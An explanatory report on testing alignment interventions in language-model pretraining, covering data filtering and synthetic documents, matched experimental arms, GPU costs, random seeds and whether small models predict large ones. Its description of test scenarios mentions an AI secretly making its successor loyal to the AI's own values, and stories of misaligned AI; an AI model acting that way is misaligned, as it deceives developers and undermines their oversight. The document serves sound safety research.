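# Paying for and sharing alignment experiments at the pretraining stage

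## What is changed during pretraining, and what has to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train the network by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Most of this happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage, which uses a huge corpus of web pages, papers and code. Later stages turn the model into a chatbot, and most work on making models safe has focused on those stages. Fewer researchers study data interventions, which are changes to the pretraining text made by removing, adding, rewriting or labelling documents, and measure whether the finished model is safer as a result.

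### How a language model is made

In pretraining the developer raises one quantity over the whole corpus. For a document x of n tokens it is

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token in view of the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum separates a true sentence from a false one. A model that becomes good at predicting internet text therefore also becomes good at producing the falsehoods, insults, private addresses and buggy code in it, as Korbak, Shi and colleagues observed in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023).

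The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short stage on long documents. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has no fixed character and can continue a forum quarrel, a legal contract or a conversation with a helpful assistant. Post-training narrows this range. The model trains on example conversations in supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of answers where one is better than the other in preference training, and on rewards for its own answers in reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo model, the stages up to the base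 model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9 days.

The boundaries of midtraining are loose. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an intermediate stage that refines data quality and extends the length of text a model can handle. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) adds that midtraining keeps general text in the mix. It uses the term continued pretraining for training with no general text, which in its experiments did worse than midtraining both on the target subject and at preserving what the model had learned before. Olmo's midtraining text includes instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like material. The stage also varies in size. It was under 2 percent of base training for Olmo and about 9 percent in one of the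 main safety experiments below, so two papers that both report a change "in midtraining" may be describing rather different amounts of training.

### Two aims

One reason to intervene is to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, such as text on modifying dangerous viruses, from the training data. The resulting models did much worse on a public set of questions about such threats, which stand in for the truly hazardous ones.

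The other reason is to shape what the model predicts an AI system will do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, test this with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its own successor can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the AI's own values. When the prompt casts a base model as an AI assistant, the model gives each option some probability. Tice and colleagues call the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour the alignment prior. They suggest that it depends on how AI is portrayed in the pretraining corpus, so a model could reasonably predict that an AI will deceive if most of the stories about AI systems in its corpus end that way.

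The evidence suggests that removing dangerous knowledge and preventing bad behaviour need different methods. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering worked well against biological knowledge, whereas earlier studies that filtered out toxic and harmful text had sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. They suggest that a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, and a model may have to represent bad behaviour to avoid it. This is a conjecture drawn from studies that differed in model size, filters and tests. It is probably too strong as a general rule, because Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by filtering out discussion of AI, although adding good examples reduced them much more.

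### Ways of changing the text

All of the methods change the sum given above. Filtering removes the terms for whole documents or single tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed about one in twelve pretraining documents. Upsampling raises the share of a chosen kind of document, so its terms appear in the sum more often.

Rewriting replaces a harmful document with a version that keeps the information but changes the setting. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this on a large scale. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. Labelling leaves the passage as it is and puts a warning marker in front of it, so the model learns to predict each token given the marker as well as the preceding text. The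 model still learns what the passage contains, but as text that follows a warning. When the model is in use, the developer can steer it away from continuations in which the warning would be likely.

Synthetic documents are machine-written texts that resemble ordinary pretraining material. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million of them, in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts in either an aligned or a misaligned way. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted a first-person comment, 53 tokens long on average, into about a tenth of all documents. In these comments, the future assistant reflects on what it has just read in the light of a written set of values. More synthetic text does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce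 their filter with documents full of wrong biology, but these often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. The researchers think this was probably because text that resembled biology was enough to help the models guess at multiple-choice answers.

### Matched models

Suppose a laboratory filters its corpus, trains a new model and finds it safer than the last one. The filter may deserve the credit. So may a larger network, newer web text, a longer run or better post-training, and the comparison cannot tell these apart. A causal claim needs matched models, which share their architecture, training settings and post-training and differ only in the one data intervention. Each version is an arm of the experiment. Tice and colleagues trained four, all with 6.9 billion parameters:

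| Arm | Pretraining text | Midtraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 500 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Filtered | 453.5 billion distinct tokens, with repeats up to 500 billion | 46.6 billion distinct tokens, with repeats up to 50 billion |
| Misalignment upsampled | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens about misaligned AI | Unfiltered text plus 500 million such tokens |
| Alignment upsampled | Unfiltered text plus 5 billion synthetic tokens about aligned AI | Unfiltered text plus 500 million such tokens |

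The cleanest comparison is between the two upsampled arms, which contain about the same amount of extra text on the same scenarios and differ only in the AI's choice. Comparing either arm with the unfiltered one adds a second difference, the amount of training text about AI. Because the synthetic documents were based on the test questions, the design also needs questions that the documents don't cover, and Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 for this purpose.

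A filtered training run is hard to match to an unfiltered one, because deleting documents leaves fewer tokens to train on. Tice and colleagues made up the difference by repeating some of the remaining documents, and O'Brien and colleagues by training for slightly more than one pass over what was left, so the filtered models saw some text twice. Minder and colleagues instead trained the filtered model on exactly the same batches as the unfiltered one, harmful documents included, but left the harmful tokens out of the training loss so that the model learned nothing directly from them. This keeps the order of the text identical but leaves the filtered model about 5.5 percent fewer tokens to learn from. Neither solution is perfect, and the choice between them could matter when the effect being measured is small.

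Experiments also need to hold fixed when the change is introduced. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining.

Chance is harder to control. Two runs with the same data but different random seeds produce somewhat different models, and measuring that difference requires training more than one model per arm, which Tice and colleagues could not afford. Their error bars show how much a result varies across eight phrasings of the prompt, but give little indication of how much it would vary if they trained the model again. They cite work that found training to be fairly stable across such repeats. Their main result, a drop in misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, is too large for this variation to be a concern, but it would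 be a concern for a gap of a few points between arms.

### Testing again after post-training

People use the finished assistant and very rarely the base model, so a difference between base models matters in practice only if it survives post-training. Post-training also aims at safety and might overwrite the difference.

Tice and colleagues put all four arms through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs. The alignment-upsampled arm kept a smaller advantage afterwards. More surprisingly, the arm trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose the misaligned option more often than the unfiltered arm as a base model, but less often after post-training. They lean towards the explanation that early exposure may make a behaviour easier for later training to find and suppress. With a single run per arm, chance may also have played some part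 in the reversal. Either way, testing only the base models would have led to the wrong conclusion about that arm's finished assistant.

Giving every arm the same post-training may still favour some arms over others. Minder and colleagues wrote their fine-tuning conversations with the same generator and set of values that had produced the comments in the pretraining text. When they used the same prompts with ordinary answers instead, the benefit of the pretraining change shrank. They took this to suggest that post-training has to attach the assistant to the character that pretraining prepared. Alternatively, the matching conversations may have favoured the arms already trained on the comments. Both explanations fit the result, so it is sensible to run each arm through more than one kind of post-training, which costs little compared with pretraining.

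Tests should also cover fine-tuning after post-training, because users and companies fine-tune models further for their own purposes. The case for early intervention looks fairly good here. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a habit of reflecting on safety disappeared quickly under further fine-tuning when the model had learned it only in post-training, and held up better when pretraining had taught it as well. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one of which had an extra midtraining stage before its alignment training. Harmless later training eroded the installed behaviour much less in that version, though this was again a single run. O'Brien and colleagues ran this kind of test on models that had no chat training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing biology knowledge, but it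 quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining.

### From small models to large ones

Before 2023, researchers had filtered toxic text out of training corpora, which made the models somewhat less capable. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with other ways of building human preferences into pretraining, using models of 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. They scored each sentence or line of the corpus with an automatic judge, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and then generated text starting from the "good" marker. On three simple tasks (avoiding insults, avoiding personal data and following a style guide for Python code), this beat ordinary pretraining, by a factor of about thirteen on insults. It also beat giving the same feedback late. On personal data, the average score for undesirable text was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and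 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google put similar markers on a fraction of the pretraining text of PaLM 2, a far larger model, in the same year, with good results for toxicity. Two studies in 2025 then compared safety interventions in models trained from scratch. Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting, refusals and labels in a model of 1.7 billion parameters and cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 percent to a little over 8 percent. Some months later, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Such a run takes roughly nine thousand times as much computation as one of the 2023 runs, measured by parameters multiplied by tokens.

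Runs of that size make the method hard to practise. A fine-tuning experiment starts from an existing model, so a researcher can repeat it many times. Testing a change to the pretraining text takes at least one training run more than the developer would have done anyway, and often several. Testing two interventions separately and together against a baseline takes four arms. Testing three in every combination takes eight, or 24 runs with three random starts for each arm. Some arms can reuse existing models or share part of their training. Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered arm from O'Brien and colleagues' released checkpoint, and in Minder and colleagues' experiment the plain arm and the one that gets its comments only in midtraining are the same model until midtraining begins. The other arms still need full runs, and Tice and colleagues put each of theirs at about 20,000 hours on a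 single Nvidia H100 chip.

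## Working out what an experiment costs

The 20,000 hours that Tice and colleagues give for each run follow fairly closely from the size of the model and the length of its corpus. A planner can therefore estimate the cost of a run before training anything. The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

with the result in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from the way training works. To predict a token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which is small for short texts and grows with their length. It also assumes that the network uses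 all its parameters on every token. Many of the largest models use a fraction of them, and then only that fraction counts.

### From tokens to chip-hours

With the study's 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The synthetic documents in the upsampled arms add about 1 percent. 20,000 hours is 72 million seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

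Tice and colleagues report a higher speed, about 4.5 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, the same arithmetic would have taken about 14,000 hours. Post-training accounts for very little of the other 6,000 hours. Supervised fine-tuning covered about 4 billion tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the arithmetic, and preference training took five hours on six newer chips. The rest probably comes from long texts in midtraining, saving and restarting the model, and rounding in the published figures. A budget should use the lower speed, because a group pays for every hour it holds the chips. Using the higher speed would underestimate the hours by about 30 percent.

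A second estimate comes from a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects. The applicants want to test whether post-training methods, such as preference training, work better in the middle of pretraining. They allow 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H200, a chip similar to the H100, to train a model of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That implies a speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little slower than the published runs achieved.

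Chip-hours also determine how long people wait for results. With 256 chips, a run of 20,000 chip-hours takes a little over three days. With 64 chips it takes 13 days, and running four such arms one after another takes more than seven weeks.

### The price of an hour

Tice and colleagues assumed a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, or about $35,000 for each model including post-training, but that price is out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a survey of the rental market, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of deals with specialised cloud firms stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. One of these firms, Nebius, raised its price for an H100 without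 a contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The same training run now costs about $55,000 at the transaction price, $71,000 at the median advertised price and $90,000 at Nebius.

Small research groups are likely to pay towards the upper end. The lower prices usually require long commitments, but a group that wants four runs of this size needs 256 chips for only about two weeks, and a year would be enough for 112 runs. The group may also be unable to find the chips, since half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026 had sold out. The calculations below use $2.74, which is probably a little low for a short experiment.

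### The full budget

The number of chip-hours in a whole experiment is

arms × seeds × (hours to train one base model + further post-training variants × hours for each)

where "seeds" counts the repeats of each arm. With more than one model size, the planner works out this product for each size and adds the results. Failed runs come on top, and so do the costs that do not multiply in this way, such as salaries.

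Model size affects cost the most. A developer who doubles the parameters usually wants more training text too, and doubling both quadruples the cost. A model of 13.8 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens would need 80,000 hours at the same chip speed, while a model a quarter of the original size trained on a quarter of the original text would need only 1,250. Adding a smaller model to an experiment therefore costs almost nothing, but adding a larger one may cost more than the rest of the experiment combined.

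Another post-training variant is cheap if the recipe is simple. Repeating the fine-tuning and preference training described above takes roughly 200 hours, or 1 percent of a run. Recipes with a lot of reinforcement learning cost more. Post-training for the larger Olmo 3 model took about a fifth as long as the stages before it, so post-training is a significant part of the budget for a group that copies a full modern recipe.

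Synthetic text costs the same however many seeds there are. The documents about aligned and misaligned AI came to about 11 billion tokens. The applicants on Manifund quote $10 per million tokens written by Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model, and half that for work submitted in batches. At the batch price, 11 billion tokens cost $55,000, before any charge for the prompts. Running an open model on the group's own chips might cost less. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters would need 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write all 11 billion. That is 3 percent of the arithmetic in one training run, although chips work much less efficiently when they generate text. Tice and colleagues used both open and commercial models.

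The cost of filtering a corpus depends heavily on the method. Tice and colleagues used keyword lists, which take almost no compute, and checked them against 529 documents they had labelled by hand. Running a small classifier with 400 million parameters over all 550 billion tokens could take about 2 percent of the compute of a training run. Processing the same tokens with Claude Sonnet 5, at $2 per million input tokens, would cost $1.1 million, five times as much as training all four arms.

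Evaluation can be cheap too. The applicants on Manifund plan to test 352 models on long simulated tasks, with another model judging millions of answers, for about $75 per model by their figures. Larger models cost more to run, so $150 is a reasonable allowance for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The applicants also add 15 percent to their chip-hours for restarts, tuning and failed runs.

They include no salaries. The best figure for salaries comes from Geodesic Research, the British non-profit that carried out the alignment pretraining study. It put the pay of three researchers at about $330,000 for six months in a request for bridge funding.

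The table combines these prices for an experiment with four arms, in thousands of dollars. Each model has two post-training variants beyond the one already included in the 20,000 hours. The last column assumes that the larger model is trained on twice as much text.

| Cost | One seed, 6.9 billion parameters | Three seeds, 6.9 billion parameters | One seed, 6.9 and 13.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
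| Training the four arms | 219 | 658 | 1,096 |
| Further post-training variants | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Failed runs (15 percent) | 34 | 101 | 166 |
| Synthetic text | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Three researchers for six months | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| Total | 644 | 1,162 | 1,720 |

In the smallest design, people cost more than computing. Using three seeds instead of one triples the computing cost but raises the total by only about 80 percent, because the researchers write the documents, build the filter and design the tests once. Repeats therefore look like better value than they would in a budget that counts only computing. The 80 percent figure holds only if the same three people can supervise twelve runs in the time they would need for four. That is optimistic, though extra runs of a working script take much less effort than the first. Using an existing baseline would save the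 cost of one run.

The Manifund proposal divides its budget differently. Of its $772,950 total, $742,500 pays for 247,500 H200-hours at $3.00 each. Most of those hours go on finishing pretraining after an intervention, because the applicants intervene at several points during the run and must train every altered model to the end so that all of them see the same amount of text. Using one pretraining seed instead of two would reduce the total to about $390,000. The hourly price matters just as much. At the $5.40 that Nebius now charges for an H200 without a contract, the compute alone would cost more than $1.3 million.

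### What a single seed leaves uncertain

What Tice and colleagues lost by being unable to afford repeated seeds can be put in a formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's score across runs that differ only in their seed. If each arm has n seeds, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

σ × √(2/n)

The standard error of the difference between two arms is about 1.4σ with one seed per arm and about 0.8σ with three, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. This improvement in precision is modest, and the greater benefit of repeated runs is that they give an estimate of σ. With only one run per arm, researchers can't tell how many standard errors a gap amounts to.

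Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 3 percentage points. The gap between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 4 points. The main result, a fall of 36 points, is more than eight times as large, but other findings are weaker. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent, which is less than one and a half standard errors. On questions the documents did not cover, both models scored 40 percent. After post-training, the model that had read those documents chose the misaligned option 27 percent of the time, against 35 percent for the unfiltered model. This surprising reversal would be just under two standard errors. If σ were 1 point, all three gaps would exceed two standard errors, and if it were 5 points, only the first would.

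The same problem affects the measured loss in general ability. Alignment pretraining lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and Tice and colleagues mention that a change in the order of the training text may have contributed. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method would want to know whether the true loss is zero or 4 points, and one run per arm is not enough to tell.

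Repeating the later stages costs less, but it deals with a different source of chance. If an arm has s pretraining seeds and each base model goes through post-training v times, the variance of the arm's average is

σ²(pretraining)/s + σ²(post-training)/(s × v)

Raising v shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The applicants on Manifund plan four repeats of the later stages and two of pretraining, which is sensible given the prices, but two pretraining seeds give only a rough estimate of the first term. An experiment with many fine-tuning seeds on a single base model could produce very narrow error bars around a result that would change by several points with another pretraining run.

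Researchers can save money by repeating only the most important arms. If the main question is whether aligned documents do better than misaligned ones, they could run three seeds for each of those two arms and one for each of the other two. Training those eight runs would cost about $440,000 at $2.74 an hour, compared with $658,000 for all twelve. Researchers could also estimate σ from many seeds of a much smaller model, on the untested assumption that larger models vary by about the same amount.

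### The same comparison at frontier scale

The largest developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure includes pretraining and reinforcement learning but not abandoned runs or smaller trials. Newer models may well have used more.

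This is about 22,000 times the compute of one run at 6.9 billion parameters. At the same chip speed, it comes to 440 million H100-hours, or $1.2 billion at $2.74 an hour. If reinforcement learning took half of the total, repeating the pretraining alone would still cost about $600 million. These are little more than order-of-magnitude estimates, because a large developer pays less than the market price and has newer chips that do more work per dollar. Even so, one extra arm costs about as much as training the original model. Four arms with three seeds each would cost as much as training twelve frontier models.

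The intervention itself is cheap by comparison. If a frontier corpus holds 30 trillion tokens, a 1 percent share of synthetic documents is 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.5 million at the batch price above. A developer could add these documents to a run it already planned, but measuring their effect on a model of that size would take a second run without them.

A developer could instead train two arms, each at 1 percent of frontier compute, with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text. Together they would take 8.8 million H100-hours and cost about $24 million in rent. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, both would finish in less than four days.

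### Chips that have other uses

A company that already has the chips pays no extra rent for an experiment. The experiment's cost is the value of what the chips would otherwise have done, such as serving customers, trying out other research ideas or training the next model. The market rent is a reasonable lower estimate of that value when somebody else would take the chips at that price. Chips were in that much demand in early 2026, since SemiAnalysis had heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters, and buyers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. When chips are that scarce, a company may value its own at well above the rent because it cannot easily replace them.

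Delay can cost more than the chips. If an experiment is meant to decide what goes into the next large run, the company cannot fix the corpus until it has trained the arms, put them through post-training, tested them and agreed on what the results mean. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. If a delay had pushed that whole rise back by a week, the company would have lost about $300 million of revenue over the quarter (the $16 billion increase divided by 52). This overstates the loss, because much of the growth came from models already on sale and serving customers costs money, but even a tenth of it would exceed the $24 million for the two arms.

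A developer can avoid much of this cost by running the comparison on older chips while still preparing the large run, or by using the result for the model after next. But the corpus and the post-training recipe may have changed by then, and the result may no longer apply.

### Whether compute is the main constraint

A shortage of staff can limit pretraining research more than a shortage of compute, even when the compute is worth more. Geodesic Research wrote in its request for funding that "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given it about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026. Geodesic was asking for $450,000 to cover six months of staffing, including the $330,000 for researchers and about $120,000 for someone to run operations. Per quarter, the H100 time was worth more than twice as much as the staffing money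 it requested.

The claim is plausible. At $1.75 an hour, $500,000 buys about 286,000 hours of chip time, or 14 runs of the size in the published study. Three researchers would have to start more than one run a week to use it all in a thirteen-week quarter, while also preparing the data, testing the models and writing up the results. One of them was still working on a doctorate, and part of the money was to let him pause it. The chip time was also for a particular quarter, so they could have lost some of it if they started slowly.

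There are reasons to be cautious about that sentence, though. It comes from a request for salaries, where one would expect such a claim, and it describes a group whose chips were donated. Donated chips can't be used to pay researchers, so such a group can be short of people while the field as a whole is short of chips. Members of the same group also say in their paper that they could not afford more seeds. The two statements may refer to different months, or they may reflect a choice about how to use limited compute. Twelve runs, enough for three seeds in each of four arms, would have cost $420,000 at the group's own price and left room for only two more experiments that quarter. Tice and colleagues write that they deliberately used their compute on several smaller models, instead of fewer and more capable ones, to cover more kinds of data intervention.

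The cost that matters most therefore depends on the design. For a few runs at around 7 billion parameters, a funder may get more results by paying for another researcher, if the group can find chips. In the three-seed design, chips take up about two thirds of the budget, and adding a second, larger model raises that to about three quarters. At 1 percent of frontier compute, renting chips for a single pair of arms would cost as much as paying the three researchers at Geodesic Research for about 36 years.

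## Deciding whether a small model can answer the question

Cost rises steeply with model size, so it makes sense to use the smallest model that gives the right answer. A small model can mislead in four ways. It may not show the behaviour. It may show the behaviour but respond to the intervention more or less strongly than a large model would. It may lead researchers to rank two interventions in the wrong order. Or it may predict how base models behave but be a poor guide to finished assistants, because commercial models go through much longer post-training, which could override the effect. Evidence against one of these problems usually isn't evidence against the others.

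### Behaviour that small models do not show

Suppose the unfiltered model in a filtering experiment answers questions about viruses no better than chance. The filtered model can hardly do worse, so the filter appears to do nothing, even if it works. A planner can detect this problem by testing the control (here, the unfiltered model) first. If the control scores close to chance, or close to zero for a behaviour such as deception, the model is too small for that test.

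Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know how well filtering removes dangerous knowledge, but could not afford to train models large enough to have much of it. They therefore removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Even then, their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on medical exam questions to show whether the filter had worked. For those models they had to rely on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and can be calculated for a model of any size.

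A small model may show a behaviour under one measure but not another. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained many small models to test how well they predict which corpus will suit a larger model. On two sets of programming problems, the small models got so few answers right that their scores gave almost no guidance. When the researchers instead measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, the small models picked the better corpus about 80 percent of the time. The same change did not help on two sets of mathematics problems.

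Safety tests with fixed answer options can also use a graded score, based on the probability a base model gives to the misaligned option, even if the model would rarely choose it. But a model with 100 million parameters may give the option some probability because of its wording, without following the scenario. A graded score makes small differences visible but can't guarantee that they are differences in the behaviour of interest. It is hard to think of any graded score for deception over a long task.

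### Effects that grow or shrink with size

Running the same experimental arms at several model sizes shows whether an effect depends on scale. Rathi and Radford tested data filtering this way at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to the parameter count. One filter deleted whole medical documents. Another used a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, and the researchers either left those tokens out of the training loss or also replaced them with a placeholder, so that the model never saw them.

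They express the effect as a compute slowdown, C/C′, where C is the compute used to train a filtered model and C′ is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for deleting documents and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. Compute in this series grows with the square of the parameter count, so the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained without medical tokens did about as well as one with 22 million.

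Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The loss curves show why. If an unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to 1/C^α and a filtered model's loss falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/C^β, then the slowdown grows as

C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold. The direction of this result looks reliable, but the figure of 7,000 is less so. An unfiltered model of 22 million parameters would be much smaller than the smallest one in the series, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the range the researchers measured.

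Whether an effect grows with model size can also depend on how one measures it. The filter suppressed more knowledge in larger models. But when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text, the larger ones needed less compute, relative to their pretraining compute, to catch up with the unfiltered models. An attacker could therefore undo the filtering with relatively less compute in a larger model. A planner who had measured only one of these effects would have had an incomplete view of how the filter's effects change with model size.

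Nearly all of this evidence is about capability. The exception is a test of refusals, in which Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the one trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Because the test used only one model size, it doesn't show how these results change with scale. Rathi and Radford suspect that their scaling results extend to filtering out text that encourages misalignment, but they did not test this. They also warn that the trend for knowledge could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from documents they find with a search tool while in use.

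### Rankings that reverse

A developer choosing between several versions of a corpus needs to know how they rank, but doesn't need the exact size of each effect. Finding out how often small models get the ranking wrong requires training every version at the large size too, which defeats the purpose of using small models. Magnusson and colleagues did this training once and released the results. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. The work took about 820,000 H100-hours, or $2.2 million at the transaction price used above.

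The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether a small model's results correctly predicted which corpus would do better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters, which need roughly 2 percent of the compute, were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to discard the worst candidates, but rather poor for choosing between the last two.

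Some of the errors are probably due to chance. For some corpora, scores on most tasks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, even at the largest size, and many pairs of corpora may differ by less than that. The errors also depended heavily on the test. Very small models could rank the corpora on one set of school science questions, but on a set of yes/no questions, only partly trained full-size models ranked them much better than guessing would.

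Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, blame another part of the usual method, which is training every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair. Before a large run, however, the developer tunes the settings to the chosen corpus. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. In one test, a popular web corpus did better than a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. Both rates were ordinary choices for a model of that size.

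They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on a separate validation text by about

−η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀ H g)

where g is the gradient of the training loss, v is the gradient of the validation loss, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The product v · g is large when learning from the corpus also helps with the validation text. The term with η² is the correction for curvature, and it grows faster as the learning rate rises. At a high enough rate it can outweigh the difference between two corpora in the other term and reverse their order. At a very low rate it almost vanishes.

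Wang and colleagues therefore propose training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 corpora with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, tuning the large model separately for each corpus, which took more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of the corpora was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these correlations correspond to small models ordering about 78 and 88 percent of pairs of corpora correctly. Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using fixed settings across corpora, but at ordinary learning rates the two studies roughly agree on how often small models order a pair correctly.

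Both studies compared ordinary web corpora by loss and by questions on general knowledge, reading and reasoning. Neither measured safety, so it is unclear whether the 80 percent figure would hold for misaligned choices. The very low learning rate may also suit safety experiments poorly, because a model trained that way learns much less and is more likely to lack the behaviour being studied altogether. The method also covers only a single pass over the text, whereas researchers often repeat documents in a filtered arm to make up for the deleted ones. A more cautious approach is to train the small model in each arm at two ordinary learning rates and check whether the arms rank in the same order.

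The filtering results give a hint of how a safety ranking could reverse. Rathi and Radford varied how aggressively their classifier marked tokens in experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters. The aggressive settings deleted more of the useful text and made the models worse in general, but with more compute they came closer to the goal of poor medical knowledge and good knowledge of everything else. A developer who tuned the filter on a very small model might therefore choose a setting that is too gentle for a large one.

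### Post-training that overrides the effect

Researchers can test whether long post-training removes an effect by giving every arm more and more of it and tracking the gap between arms. Model size could matter too, if large models hold on to pretrained behaviour more or less firmly than small ones. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to behaviour learned in pretraining, and call the tendency elasticity.

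Repeating the test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters showed that larger models had a faster first decline and a slower later one. The same pattern appeared as pretraining increased, in checkpoints of another model taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews gave similar results, so this evidence is partly about safety and partly about style.

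Ji and colleagues compare a model to springs joined end to end. In their theory, when a model is trained a little further, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the set of safe answers, the model's fit to the safe answers worsens a thousand times as much as its fit to the corpus. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they list as its main theoretical limitation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples and repeats the finding that larger models rebound more strongly.

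If the theory is right, a change to the pretraining text should survive post-training better in a large model, so a small experiment would underestimate the change's value. Safety added only in post-training would also become more fragile as models grow.

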